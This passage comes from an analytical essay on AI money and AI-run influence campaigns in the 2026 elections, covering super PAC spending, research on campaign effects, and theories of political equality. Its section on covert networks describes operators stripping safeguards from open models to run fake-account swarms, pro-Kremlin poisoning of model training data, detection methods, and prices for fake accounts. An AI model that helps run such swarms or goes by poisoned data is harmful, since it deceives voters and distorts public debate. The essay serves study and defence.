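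Musk spent more than the three groups combined. The figures for the two AI networks add up to at least $117 million, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million for all AI super PACs. The $79 million covers 68 House and Senate seats, while the higher total may include money for state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and costs that don't belong to any one seat.

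White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports a combined $250 million for the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Stan's $79 million comes from the tracker that White runs. Adding Fairshake's $166 million gives $245 million, which is consistent with White's total, and smaller cryptocurrency committees could account for the remaining $5 million.

### Safe seats and close races

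Leading the Future's 41 wins are a poor measure of its success because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. The group spent about $10 million in the general election, most of it on seats its candidates were almost certain to win, according to Stan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records before election day and found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

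White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which buys or rewards loyalty and raises a group's success rate. In 2024 the cryptocurrency group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates. Forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning and another five at least 75%. Even if the other seven had no chance, about 28 of the 39 should have won without the endorsement. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of what the money achieved.

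News organisations had called twelve competitive races by the morning after the election. By White's count, the side with AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of them. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. A chart in the same article gives $74 million of $92.4 million for the losing side, so its share was between 73% and 80%.

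Most of that money was spent on one race. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, from winning a Senate seat in Ohio, but he won. Without Ohio, the losing side of the list received about $11 million, less than the winning side.

Ohio is also the best example of how a national swing can hide the effect of money. In 2024 cryptocurrency groups spent about $40 million against Brown, then a sitting senator, and he lost. Many people in the industry took this as proof that opposing it could end a career. In 2026 the industry spent more against him, and he won. Republicans did well nationally in 2024 and Democrats did well in 2026, which probably explains more of the difference than anything the industry did. The spending may have reduced Brown's vote both times.

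In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats also beat Republicans backed by the AI or cryptocurrency industry in Senate races in Maine, Iowa, Texas, Michigan and Kansas. The AI industry had spent only $81,000 in Kansas, too little to test whether spending affected the result. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when the country swung toward Democrats, so these races are not nine independent tests of the effect of money.

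### The Alex Bores primary

Voters in a US primary choose among candidates from the same party, so party loyalty can't guide them and money might have more effect. According to Sledge, the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act regulating advanced AI, was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June.

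According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The total, about $23 million, is slightly higher than Sledge's figure, perhaps because the two counted different committees. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter. In the contest formula with r = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, so a side that spends $15 million against $8.1 million has a 65% chance and should still lose about one race in three. With r = 0.5, its chance falls to 58%. A researcher would need about 350 races with the same spending ratio to tell those two values apart with reasonable confidence. The formula also leaves out the candidates' own campaigns, their reputations and what voters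 already thought about AI.

It is also unclear which side's policy won, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. If Leading the Future wanted to punish someone who had written a state AI law, it succeeded while spending about half as much as its rival. If it wanted a congressman who favours light regulation, it may have gained nothing. The race then mobilised donors on the other side. Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and Leading the Future cut back its spending on congressional races.

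When rivals spend on this scale, the effect of each side's money is hard to see, because moving many votes in opposite directions could produce the same result as moving none. But both networks supported the development of AI and drew largely on technology fortunes, while many voters wanted fewer data centres. On the day of the general election, voters in about 40 cities approved restrictions on data centres (counts range from 40 of 41 ballot measures to 43 cities). These votes suggest that two rich rivals don't necessarily crowd out a third position if many people already hold it and can vote on it directly.

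### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns also used AI to make advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on advertisements made at least partly with AI, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an earlier count by the same group, which found $137 million spent on 220 videos up to 11 October, before the last weeks of the campaign. In 2024 the group had found less than $50,000 in such spending.

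Most of the money in such counts presumably pays to show the advertisements, since a video made with AI costs little. Cheap video helps small campaigns, but airtime costs the same for everybody. Text canvassing is similar, because the AI agent costs little but getting a voter's attention costs a lot.

Some of the videos were absurd, such as one in which Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, showed his opponent inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians in Greek armour. Others could have misled viewers, such as an advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, that showed his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech. Rogers and Paxton both lost their races. More than 70% of the videos that Wesleyan found by October had no AI disclaimer.

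More than 90% of the spending on these advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The strategists NHPR interviewed said the advertisements hadn't been decisive, but this was their impression, and nobody ran a controlled test. Because Republicans used AI far more and also had a bad year, we can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of being Republican using their results. Showing randomly chosen voters similar advertisements with and without AI would be a much better test.

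### What earlier research found about campaign money

Researchers had doubted for decades that campaign money buys much. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) took up Tullock's question of why companies don't give far more if donations buy policy. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent almost $2 trillion a year. The paper reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected one. The paper concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

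This work predates super PACs, which began in 2010. In 2000 most of the money came from individuals who gave modest sums, and one donor couldn't have supplied a large part of a party's budget. So the argument that donors mostly treat politics as a hobby may still fit someone who gives $50, but it applies less well to someone who gives $445 million, or to an industry whose profits depend on one law.

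Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns sent mail, phoned voters or knocked on doors. Their best estimate was that this contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact made early in a campaign could change minds, but the effect disappeared by election day. They did find effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

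If this holds for AI agents, even 0.03 points per voter would be too high for a general election, and the $100 that Chen and colleagues give for conventional persuasion would be too low. Their estimate comes from surveys taken soon after people saw a message, while the field experiments measured what campaigns achieved under ordinary conditions. A referendum on night flights would be more like the ballot measures, so the owner's agents would have a better chance there than in a race for Congress.

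Later research has been more encouraging for spenders. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising won votes in elections from 2000 to 2018. The effects were much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential ones, probably because voters know less about the candidates. A donor who wants to change results might therefore do better to spend on a state treasurer's race, or perhaps a city council race, than on the presidency.

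*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements worked better than others, and it was hard to tell in advance which ones. Testing helps campaigns find the better ones, and it is most valuable to those that can afford to show them to millions of people. AI agents that text voters could run such tests continuously by trying different opening questions and comparing the replies. If so, AI would make campaign spending more effective by improving the choice of message, though the gain might be small, since tailoring added little in the persuasion experiments.

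### Seats, access and the agenda

Donors may want something other than victory for their candidates. A group that doesn't change the outcome of any race can still get meetings with the winners or keep a bill from reaching a vote.

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its members and the legislator. The organisation chose at random whether to describe the attendees as local constituents or local donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. The experiment shows that money can help people get access to senior officials even when the number of voters who share their view is the same, but it doesn't show that the meetings changed any policy.

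This kind of influence suits donors who back safe candidates. Leading the Future's 41 winning candidates would probably have won without its help, but many may still take its calls. Donors also choose whom to approach. *Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer, 2016) found that when members of Congress lost their seats on a committee, the industries it oversees gave them less. Cryptocurrency groups made similar choices in 2026. They spent $1.9 million to help Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets but lost his race. They also spent $13.5 million against the opponent of Pete Ricketts, a Senate Banking Committee member who won his.

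Blocking a federal law is easier than passing one. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so 41 senators can stop most bills. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation could not pass without those 60 votes. Comparing the two networks by their number of wins does not account for this, since Public First needs far more support in Congress to pass a law than Leading the Future needs to block one.

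Money can also influence lawmakers who never receive any. After seeing a network spend $8.1 million against Bores, a state legislator might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in any election result. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election, which it could use for the same purpose in 2028. How well the threat of such spending works depends on how often the spending succeeds. White argues that Fairshake's power comes largely from lawmakers' fear, and that Brown's victory gives them less reason to be afraid.

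Candidates don't always take the positions of the groups that spend money to support them, either. Donalds backed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal safeguards. Both had to consider voters as well as donors, and two thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear those voters more than the industry's money.

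That fear depends on voters paying attention. Data centres were a visible local issue in 2026 and many people had strong opinions about them, but far fewer follow the rules on digital assets or the wording of an exemption. Money probably has its greatest advantage on less visible questions like these, where a lawmaker hears from the industry and almost nobody else. The airline owner could lose every council race and still get what he wants if the committee that handles the airport never puts the night-flight ban on its agenda. The nurse's assistant can draft an objection and tell her when the committee meets, but it can't get her a private conversation with the chair.

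## Covert networks of AI accounts on social media

Someone who spends money on an election or asks a committee chair for a meeting can usually be identified. On social media, a principal can hide by giving each agent an invented identity. The airline owner could run a thousand accounts that pose as residents, post worries about lost jobs and agree with one another, and neither the nurse nor the council would know that one man controlled them all. In 2026, investigators described several networks of roughly this kind, in which AI agents carried out much of the activity.

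### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials and security researchers had traced such campaigns to Iran, China and two private companies in Israel. The operators had downloaded open Chinese AI models, which anyone can copy and modify, and used them to build hundreds of agents that opened and ran fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. In most cases they had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. In a longer version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, pointed out that no company can intervene when an open model runs on private hardware.

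The officials spoke anonymously, called the campaigns crude and revealed almost nothing about the Chinese one. The Iranian campaign worried them most. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. This was probably the network that Meta said it had removed. *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, from the Combat Antisemitism Movement, reports that the removed network had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers.

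One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded in 2023. Its agents commented on the Israeli election of October 2026, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told the Times that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and that the agents' activity was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that the agents hadn't been very successful at boosting engagement.

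Posting on both sides fits a test better than a campaign for a paying client, and nobody has named a client. But someone trying to inflame an argument would also post on both sides. Whatever the purpose, Israelis who answered these accounts before an election were arguing with software and had no way to know it. Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about its experiment, according to a Hebrew article on the news site ynet. In the same article, a Meta spokesperson said the activity looked like a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts and that automated systems had removed most of them.

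The Times linked the second Israeli campaign to a commercial operation that Meta had described in August, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) calls the operation an influence-for-hire business that probably served several clients. The business set up accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of automated accounts then used AI to write relevant comments under those accounts' posts, to make the posts look popular and reach more people.

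Meta found some use of generative AI in every covert network it described in that report, but said it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale. That is a more cautious account than the officials gave the Times. Both could be right if only a few campaigns have used agents that extensively.

| Network that Meta removed | Accounts, Pages and groups | Advertising spend | Followers |
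|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli business, several countries | 1,263 | About $100 | About 280,000 |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 38 | About $21,400 | About 190,000 |
| Iranian, aimed at the US | 35 | Not reported | About 79,000 |
| Iranian, aimed at African countries | 48 | Not reported | About 17,000 |
| Russian, aimed at Hungary | 10 | About $1,400 | About 15,000 |
| Russian, with an invented think tank | 24 | About $6,400 | About 400 |

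The follower totals may count some people twice and may include other fake accounts, and advertising is only part of a network's cost. Still, the table shows no sign that networks that spent more on advertising had more followers. The network with the invented think tank spent 64 times as much on advertising as the Israeli business and had AI-generated faces, videos, biographies and research articles, yet almost nobody followed it.

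### What agreement is worth as evidence

People reasonably treat agreement as evidence. If several unconnected neighbours say a restaurant made them ill, it makes sense to eat elsewhere. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) that AI swarms exploit this habit. A crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently, and accounts under one controller don't.

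Suppose a resident has no idea whether a ban on night flights would cost the city many jobs. Suppose also that a typical neighbour who comments on the question would say yes 60% of the time if this were true and 40% of the time if it were false. One comment that says yes then multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, which takes the resident from 50% to 60% confidence. Ten such comments from independent neighbours multiply the odds ten times over:

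1.5^10 ≈ 58

That raises her estimate to about 98%. But if the airline owner's agents wrote all ten comments, and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, the comments are not evidence and her estimate should stay at 50%. *Synthetic consensus* is the false impression of wide agreement created when one controller runs many accounts. It is the false-identity problem from the contest formula, except that here the public does the counting.

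The resident can protect herself by being suspicious, but this has a cost. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a hundred that a single controller wrote all ten comments. The ten comments then multiply the odds by

(0.99 × 0.6^10 + 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.4^10 + 0.01) ≈ 1.6

The ten matching comments now count for about as much as one comment from a trusted neighbour. They lose so much weight because ten honest neighbours would rarely all agree on a question like this, while someone who controls ten accounts can always make them agree. Real people don't do this calculation, but it suggests how a small risk of swarms could make genuine agreement almost useless as evidence. If ten nurses really did agree about the noise, their agreement would carry almost none of the weight it should.

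Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI accounts to plant the same story in communities that otherwise disagree, so that it appears to have support from both sides. They also think people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to believe than to evidence. This could matter a great deal for moral questions, such as whether a common farming practice is cruel. A swarm could make a view held by a fifth of the public look like a majority opinion or a fringe one.

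A swarm may also have influence without convincing anyone. Thousands of fake critics could harass a journalist or campaigner until they withdrew from public life. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome being exposed, since news of a fake network makes people doubt real ones. They also say that opponents can dismiss a real person as a bot.

If feeds fill with AI posts, readers and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. The airline owner probably has a verified account and friends with large audiences, while the nurse has neither. She could therefore lose influence even if no swarm posted about night flights.

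Schroeder and colleagues also discuss attempts to influence AI systems. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get the text into language models' training data. If this works, everyone who asks an assistant about a subject the articles cover could get an answer shaped by one government. Giving each person an equally good assistant wouldn't help, because all the assistants would share the same distortion.

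### From botnets to swarms

Covert campaigns long depended on people. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed staff to run fake American accounts during the 2016 US election. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the operation on Twitter, in which researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, which the study's measures wouldn't necessarily capture.

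Older botnets, networks of automated accounts, were cheaper but easy to recognise. They repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule to make a subject look popular. The fox8 network was an intermediate step between these and the campaigns of 2026. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who co-wrote the *Science* article, describes it in an article that Salon republished. In 2023 his group found the network, which had more than a thousand accounts on X that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. The accounts held realistic discussions with one another and with people, which led X's recommendation algorithm to show their posts more widely.

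The group's own detection program couldn't tell the fox8 accounts from human ones. The researchers found them only because the operators had carelessly let them post messages in which ChatGPT refused a request on the grounds that it broke OpenAI's rules. Operators using an open model without safeguards would be free of a developer's control and wouldn't leave this clue, which is one of the easiest ways to catch them.

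Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to how people respond, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. A swarm could also run a huge number of small experiments to find the wording that gets the best response, then spread it through all its accounts. No published evidence shows that any of the 2026 campaigns met the whole definition. The officials who called them crude were describing automation of the older methods, and any capabilities beyond that are a projection.

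Menczer's group also simulated a social network to compare tactics that inauthentic accounts could use to manipulate a target community, in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024). Menczer reports that infiltration, which means getting members of the community to follow the accounts, was by far the most effective. His summary doesn't quantify the damage.

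An example helps show why it matters so much whether people follow fake accounts. Suppose a resident follows 100 real accounts that each post once a day, and her feed shows only accounts she follows. A million fake accounts that she doesn't follow add nothing to her feed, however often they post. If she follows five of them and each posts four times a day, they supply 20 of the 120 posts in her daily feed, or 17%. If she shares some of these, her friends get them from someone they trust.

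Real platforms also recommend posts from strangers, and fox8 took advantage of this. A simulated community can't show how many real residents would follow a fake neighbour. The Iranian network suggests that tens of thousands of people will follow an account for its memes, though they may ignore its politics.

### What a false voice costs

In autumn 2025 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, tested how cheap fake engagement is by buying it for its own non-political posts. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) report in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* that €252 bought about 100,000 fake likes, comments, views and other reactions from 30,011 accounts. They give the same total for a separate test of advertisements, so one of the figures may be a mistake. In the advertisement test, €121 bought 17,442 fake comments, or about 0.7 cents each.

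An operator who wants to control the accounts, as IntelEye did, has to get past the platforms' checks on new accounts. Verifying one account on X or Instagram cost an average of about 10 US cents in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in a second Jerusalem Post article. If only one in ten accounts worked, as at IntelEye, verification would cost about a dollar per working account.

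| What a principal buys | Price of one | Number for 1,000 in the same currency |
|---|---|---|
| Comment from a fake account, 2025 | About 0.7 euro cents | About 144,000 |
| Verification of a fake X or Instagram account | About 10 US cents | 10,000 |
| Fake comment to the FCC, 2017 | About 49 US cents | About 2,000 |
| Working fake account, if one in ten survives | About $1 | 1,000 |
| AI text conversation with a voter, at an assumed 3 cents a text | About $2.60 | About 390 |
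| 14-minute conversation with a professional canvasser | About £33 | About 30 |

The first four rows list prices for the appearance of support, and the last two list prices for a real person's attention. At these prices, money hardly limits how many supporters a principal can invent. The airline owner could afford a thousand working accounts, but so could the nurse's neighbours if they were willing to deceive people. The advantage then goes first to whoever is willing to lie, as the student who faked millions of net neutrality comments showed, and only then to whoever can pay for accounts that last and that people want to follow.

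The rich could gain a larger advantage if identities became moderately expensive. Verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with 26 cents in the US and 10 cents in the UK. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices to SIM card costs and photo identity rules. At Japanese prices, 10,000 verifications would cost about $49,000, which might stop a student or a residents' group but not an airline.

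The Cambridge researchers also examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Users of both apps can see which country a phone number comes from, so a campaign needs local accounts. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where someone can easily use an account from one country to pose as a resident of another. The rises suggest that political campaigns are buying accounts, though scammers may also be busier before an election.

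The visible market is small. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit estimated for the NATO centre that one provider had received about $265,000 over two years and another about $124,000. Together, these sums are less than a thousandth of what Musk spent on the 2026 elections. Most of what the commercial accounts promoted, such as cryptocurrency scams, was unrelated to politics. But Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, said state-backed operators often use their own closed systems, which these estimates would miss. In Pakistan, Meta found about 575,000 mostly inactive accounts that it thinks someone was storing to sell later, since older accounts look more believable than new ones.

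### Finding accounts that act together

Platforms can raise the price of fake accounts by removing them. Five weeks after the NATO centre's purchases, half of the fake accounts were gone on average, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. The share ranged from 82% on X to 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok. A fake account on X cost about 1.3 euro cents, so with 82% removed, each remaining account cost about 7 cents. Even with 99% removed, each would cost only €1.30. Removals over five weeks also matter less to an owner who needs the accounts only for the week before a vote.

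Detection used to depend on finding accounts that behaved too much alike, and this still catches some networks. According to The New Arab's *Fake Iranian accounts promoted Netanyahu in Israeli election*, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz identified 1,653 accounts on X in November 2026 that had posed as Iranians and promoted Netanyahu before the election. Two of them had published 109 identical posts. Netanyahu's office and his party denied involvement, and nobody has identified the operators. FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group, used similar signs to connect more than 100 accounts with AI-generated profile pictures to the far-right Otzma Yehudit party. According to Ynetnews' *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army*, these accounts repeated one or two messages in many variations under each post.

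A careful swarm would avoid such repetition, so researchers are looking for weaker signs across many posts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, used GPT to write artificial messages and mixed them into real social media data, so that detection programs could be tested on messages known to be artificial. Of the several programs tested, one based on the language model RoBERTa did best. Grimme combined its classifications of single messages over time, by user and by topic. In this artificial test, the approach recovered clear patterns of small campaigns.

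Judging an account by several of its posts can be much more accurate than judging each post alone. Suppose a program flags 60% of AI posts and 10% of human posts, and 2% of accounts belong to a swarm. If everyone posts equally often, only about 11% of the flagged posts come from the swarm, so removing them would mostly silence real people. If the program instead checked 20 posts from each account and flagged the accounts with at least seven suspect posts, it would catch more than 99% of the swarm's accounts, and about 89% of the accounts it flagged would belong to the swarm. These figures are too optimistic because they assume that the program's errors are independent, whereas it will repeatedly flag a person whose style resembles a machine's.

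The operator could respond by spreading the same posts over ten times as many accounts, so that each account posts only twice. This would require ten times as many identities, a small expense at the prices above. An investigator would then have to group posts by topic and time, as Grimme did.

Grimme applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Nobody knows which of those posts were actually AI-generated or coordinated, so this is weaker evidence than the artificial test. Some of the AI text may have come from ordinary people who used an assistant. Open models with altered training may also write differently from the GPT messages in the test.

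Menczer's group looks instead at behaviour, such as when accounts post, how they move through a network and how their stories develop. Meta says it found the networks in its August report through such signals and that these methods still work against campaigns that use AI. But a platform can only report the networks it has found, and Meta has an interest in describing its defences as effective.

Behavioural detection also risks catching honest campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real grassroots movements often act in sudden bursts that look coordinated. If, on the evening before the council's vote, a thousand residents asked assistants built on the same model to write posts about night flights, the posts would be similar in timing, content and style. An automatic filter might remove them and miss a well-funded swarm that had imitated ordinary users for months. Schroeder and colleagues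 therefore propose, among other remedies, better proof that an account belongs to a real person.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

The effect of the 2026 campaigns on what people believe has not been measured. *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta's 2026 article in Lawfare, reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. DiResta accepts that the gains in quantity and quality are real but leaves open whether such campaigns influence public opinion. Follower counts are weak evidence of influence, because a person can follow an account without reading it, read a post without believing it, or already hold the belief it expresses.

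Even under generous assumptions, the Iranian network would have had a tiny effect on national opinion. If all 79,400 followers were real Americans, they would be about one American in 4,300. If the accounts moved each of them by 13 points on some question, as much as a conversation with an AI did in the British experiments, average opinion in the country would move by 0.003 points. Reading memes probably has far less effect than a 14-minute conversation, though shares and comments would have carried the posts beyond the followers.

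The NATO centre's advertisements also suggest that exposure alone produces little response. They cost €130 and received 206,234 views and 200 likes, about one like per thousand views. A real campaign might do better, because the content wasn't political and the researchers weren't trying to persuade anyone.

This case for doubt has two weaknesses. First, researchers may be unable to detect effects that exist. Menczer writes that they no longer have the access to platform data they need to detect and monitor such campaigns, and that the US government has cut funding for research on the subject. Without data on who saw which posts, nobody can repeat the study of the 2016 Russian operation for 2026. A controlled experiment on a live platform would have to deceive real people, which was the objection to IntelEye's test and to the Zurich researchers' accounts on Reddit.

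Survey experiments can also miss the effects of these campaigns because, like bulk letters to officials, the campaigns may work without changing the public's mind. The Iranian accounts tagged journalists and politicians, who may judge public opinion partly from the replies they get. A survey experiment wouldn't detect a journalist wrongly concluding that voters were angry. Some operators try to create such false impressions directly. A Russian network that Meta removed ran surveys with leading questions and advertised the results as statistics. In Israel, people can hire bots to vote in online polls, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence is coming for Israel’s voters*. Those polls are unreliable and less respected than ordinary ones, but they produce headlines that can influence wavering voters.

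The effect could also be much larger locally than nationally. The residents' group for the streets under the flight path might have 400 members, with perhaps 30 commenting regularly. Thirty fake neighbours would double the number of regular commenters, for about $30 at the prices above. If the fake neighbours all opposed the ban, a councillor reading the group to gauge opinion would see an evenly divided neighbourhood, even if every real commenter supported the ban.

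## Whether influence should follow the number of people who hold a view

If the airline owner fills a residents' group with invented neighbours, most people would say he has cheated. It is harder to say what he does wrong if he campaigns under his own name and makes only true claims, but has a million agents to the nurse's one. A natural answer is that influence should follow the number of people who hold a view, so that one man's money can't outweigh a thousand residents. Philosophers disagree about this, and their positions imply different lines between fair and unfair campaigning.

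### Impact and influence

In his 1987 essay *What is Equality? Part 4: Political Equality*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated two kinds of political power. A person's *impact* is the difference she makes on her own, for example by casting one vote for the ban on night flights. Her *influence* also includes the difference she makes by persuading other people to vote the same way. In a referendum, the nurse and the owner have the same impact, but he has far more influence if his agents persuade 500 other voters to change their votes.

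Dworkin began from the principle that a government must treat all its citizens with equal concern. Josse, in *Dworkin and Political Equality*, points out that this principle could apply to a government's decisions or to its procedures for making them. Dworkin thought that citizens should have equal impact but that nobody should try to give them equal influence. People who follow politics closely, argue well or have earned their neighbours' trust will always persuade more people than others. To equalise influence, a government would have to hold them back. The nurse might have to stop campaigning after a few evenings so that a neighbour who never thinks about the airport could have as much influence as she does.

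Dworkin argued that when rich people's influence seems different from the nurse's, the real complaint is about their wealth. If the owner's fortune is unjust, so is whatever he gets with it, including influence. If everyone had a fair share of resources and some people chose to spend more of theirs on politics, the resulting differences in influence would be fair.

This is hard to apply in a real city. The council can't decide whether the owner's fortune is fair before it reads his letters, and no existing society has the fair distribution that the argument assumes. Dworkin himself later supported limits on campaign spending. In a 1996 article quoted in Estlund's *Political Quality* (2000), he wrote that everyone should get a fair and roughly equal chance to have their opinions noticed.

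### Equal opportunity for influence

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for much of the later debate, argued that everyone must have the same basic liberties in law and that the political liberties must also have *fair value*. This means that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing politics, whatever their wealth. As Estlund notes, Rawls was stricter about political influence than about income. His *difference principle* allows unequal incomes if the inequality benefits the worst-off, but he made no such exception there. The owner, for example, couldn't justify having more political influence by pointing to the jobs his airline creates.

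Part of Rawls's reason was that public debate has limited space, so people with more money can crowd out the rest. Suppose a councillor has time to read twenty letters a week, chosen at random. If each side sends twenty, she reads about ten from the nurse's side. If the owner sends 380 while the nurse and her neighbours still send twenty, she reads about one of theirs.

Joshua Cohen developed a similar view in his 2001 essay *Money, Politics, and Political Equality*. He argued that citizens should have equal rights to take part in politics, votes of roughly equal weight and equal opportunities for political influence. Because the standard concerns opportunity, it allows some people to have more influence than others, as when a neighbour persuades half the street because she has measured the noise. Cohen objected to arrangements in which a person's chance of being heard depends on economic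 position. In an earlier essay, also quoted by Estlund, he described an ideal debate as one in which the distribution of power and resources "does not shape their chances to contribute to deliberation".

If everyone agreed that the airline owner earned his money fairly, Dworkin's 1987 position would give him no complaint about a million honest agents, but Rawls and Cohen would still object. The legal scholar Richard Hasen has since used political equality to defend campaign spending limits, according to The New Rambler's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*. US courts, however, reject political equality as a ground for such limits, as New America's *Political Opportunity* (2015) explains.

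### Estlund's case for unequal influence

The philosopher David Estlund thinks equal influence is the wrong goal because it may leave everyone with less debate. Tossing a coin would give all citizens equal influence over the night flights, but hardly anyone would want the council to decide that way, because people want good decisions as well as fair procedures. Estlund compares a debate in which one side speaks for sixty minutes and the other for fifty with a debate in which each side speaks for two. The audience would probably learn more from the unequal debate.

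He distinguishes *input*, the absolute amount a person contributes to politics, from *influence*, that person's share of the total. In the contest formula, input corresponds to x and influence to the share when r = 1. Everyone can increase their input at once, but not their influence. For simplicity, he measures input in money.

He also rules out claims to more influence based on superior wisdom, because even if some citizens are wiser than others, reasonable people will disagree about who they are. Any case for unequal input therefore has to rest on the total amount of debate.

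Estlund then argues that inequality can be justified even under assumptions that favour equality. He assumes that, for a given total of input, a more equal distribution leads to better decisions, so an unequal arrangement can beat an equal one only by producing more input overall. He also assumes that when some people gain input and those below them gain nothing, the inequality does more harm than the extra debate does good. From these assumptions he derives the *Epistemic Difference Principle* ("epistemic" here refers to how well a procedure finds right answers): a departure from strict equality improves decisions only if everyone's input rises. Even then, too much inequality could cancel the gain.

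His example is a city of 200,000 voters in which each person contributes $5 to election campaigns, the most that everyone could give equally. The city lets people buy vouchers worth $50 each to a campaign. The first costs $50 and each further one costs 75% more than the last, so five cost $1,027.55. The city divides the money paid above face value among those who buy none, as free vouchers. If 5% of voters buy vouchers, with equal numbers buying one, two, three, four and five, the other 95% each get a free voucher worth about $14. Everyone then contributes at least $19, the largest contributors give $255, and total contributions rise from $1 million to about $5.1 million.

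This may be an improvement by Estlund's standard, though he says nobody can tell whether the extra debate outweighs the inequality. But the 5% who buy vouchers would go from 5% of the influence to about 30%. The other 95% would still be better off if voters have time to listen to all the extra campaigning, because they would be saying nearly four times as much as before. If voters' attention is already full, as the councillor's is, they would be worse off, because what matters then is their share of the influence, which would fall to about 70%.

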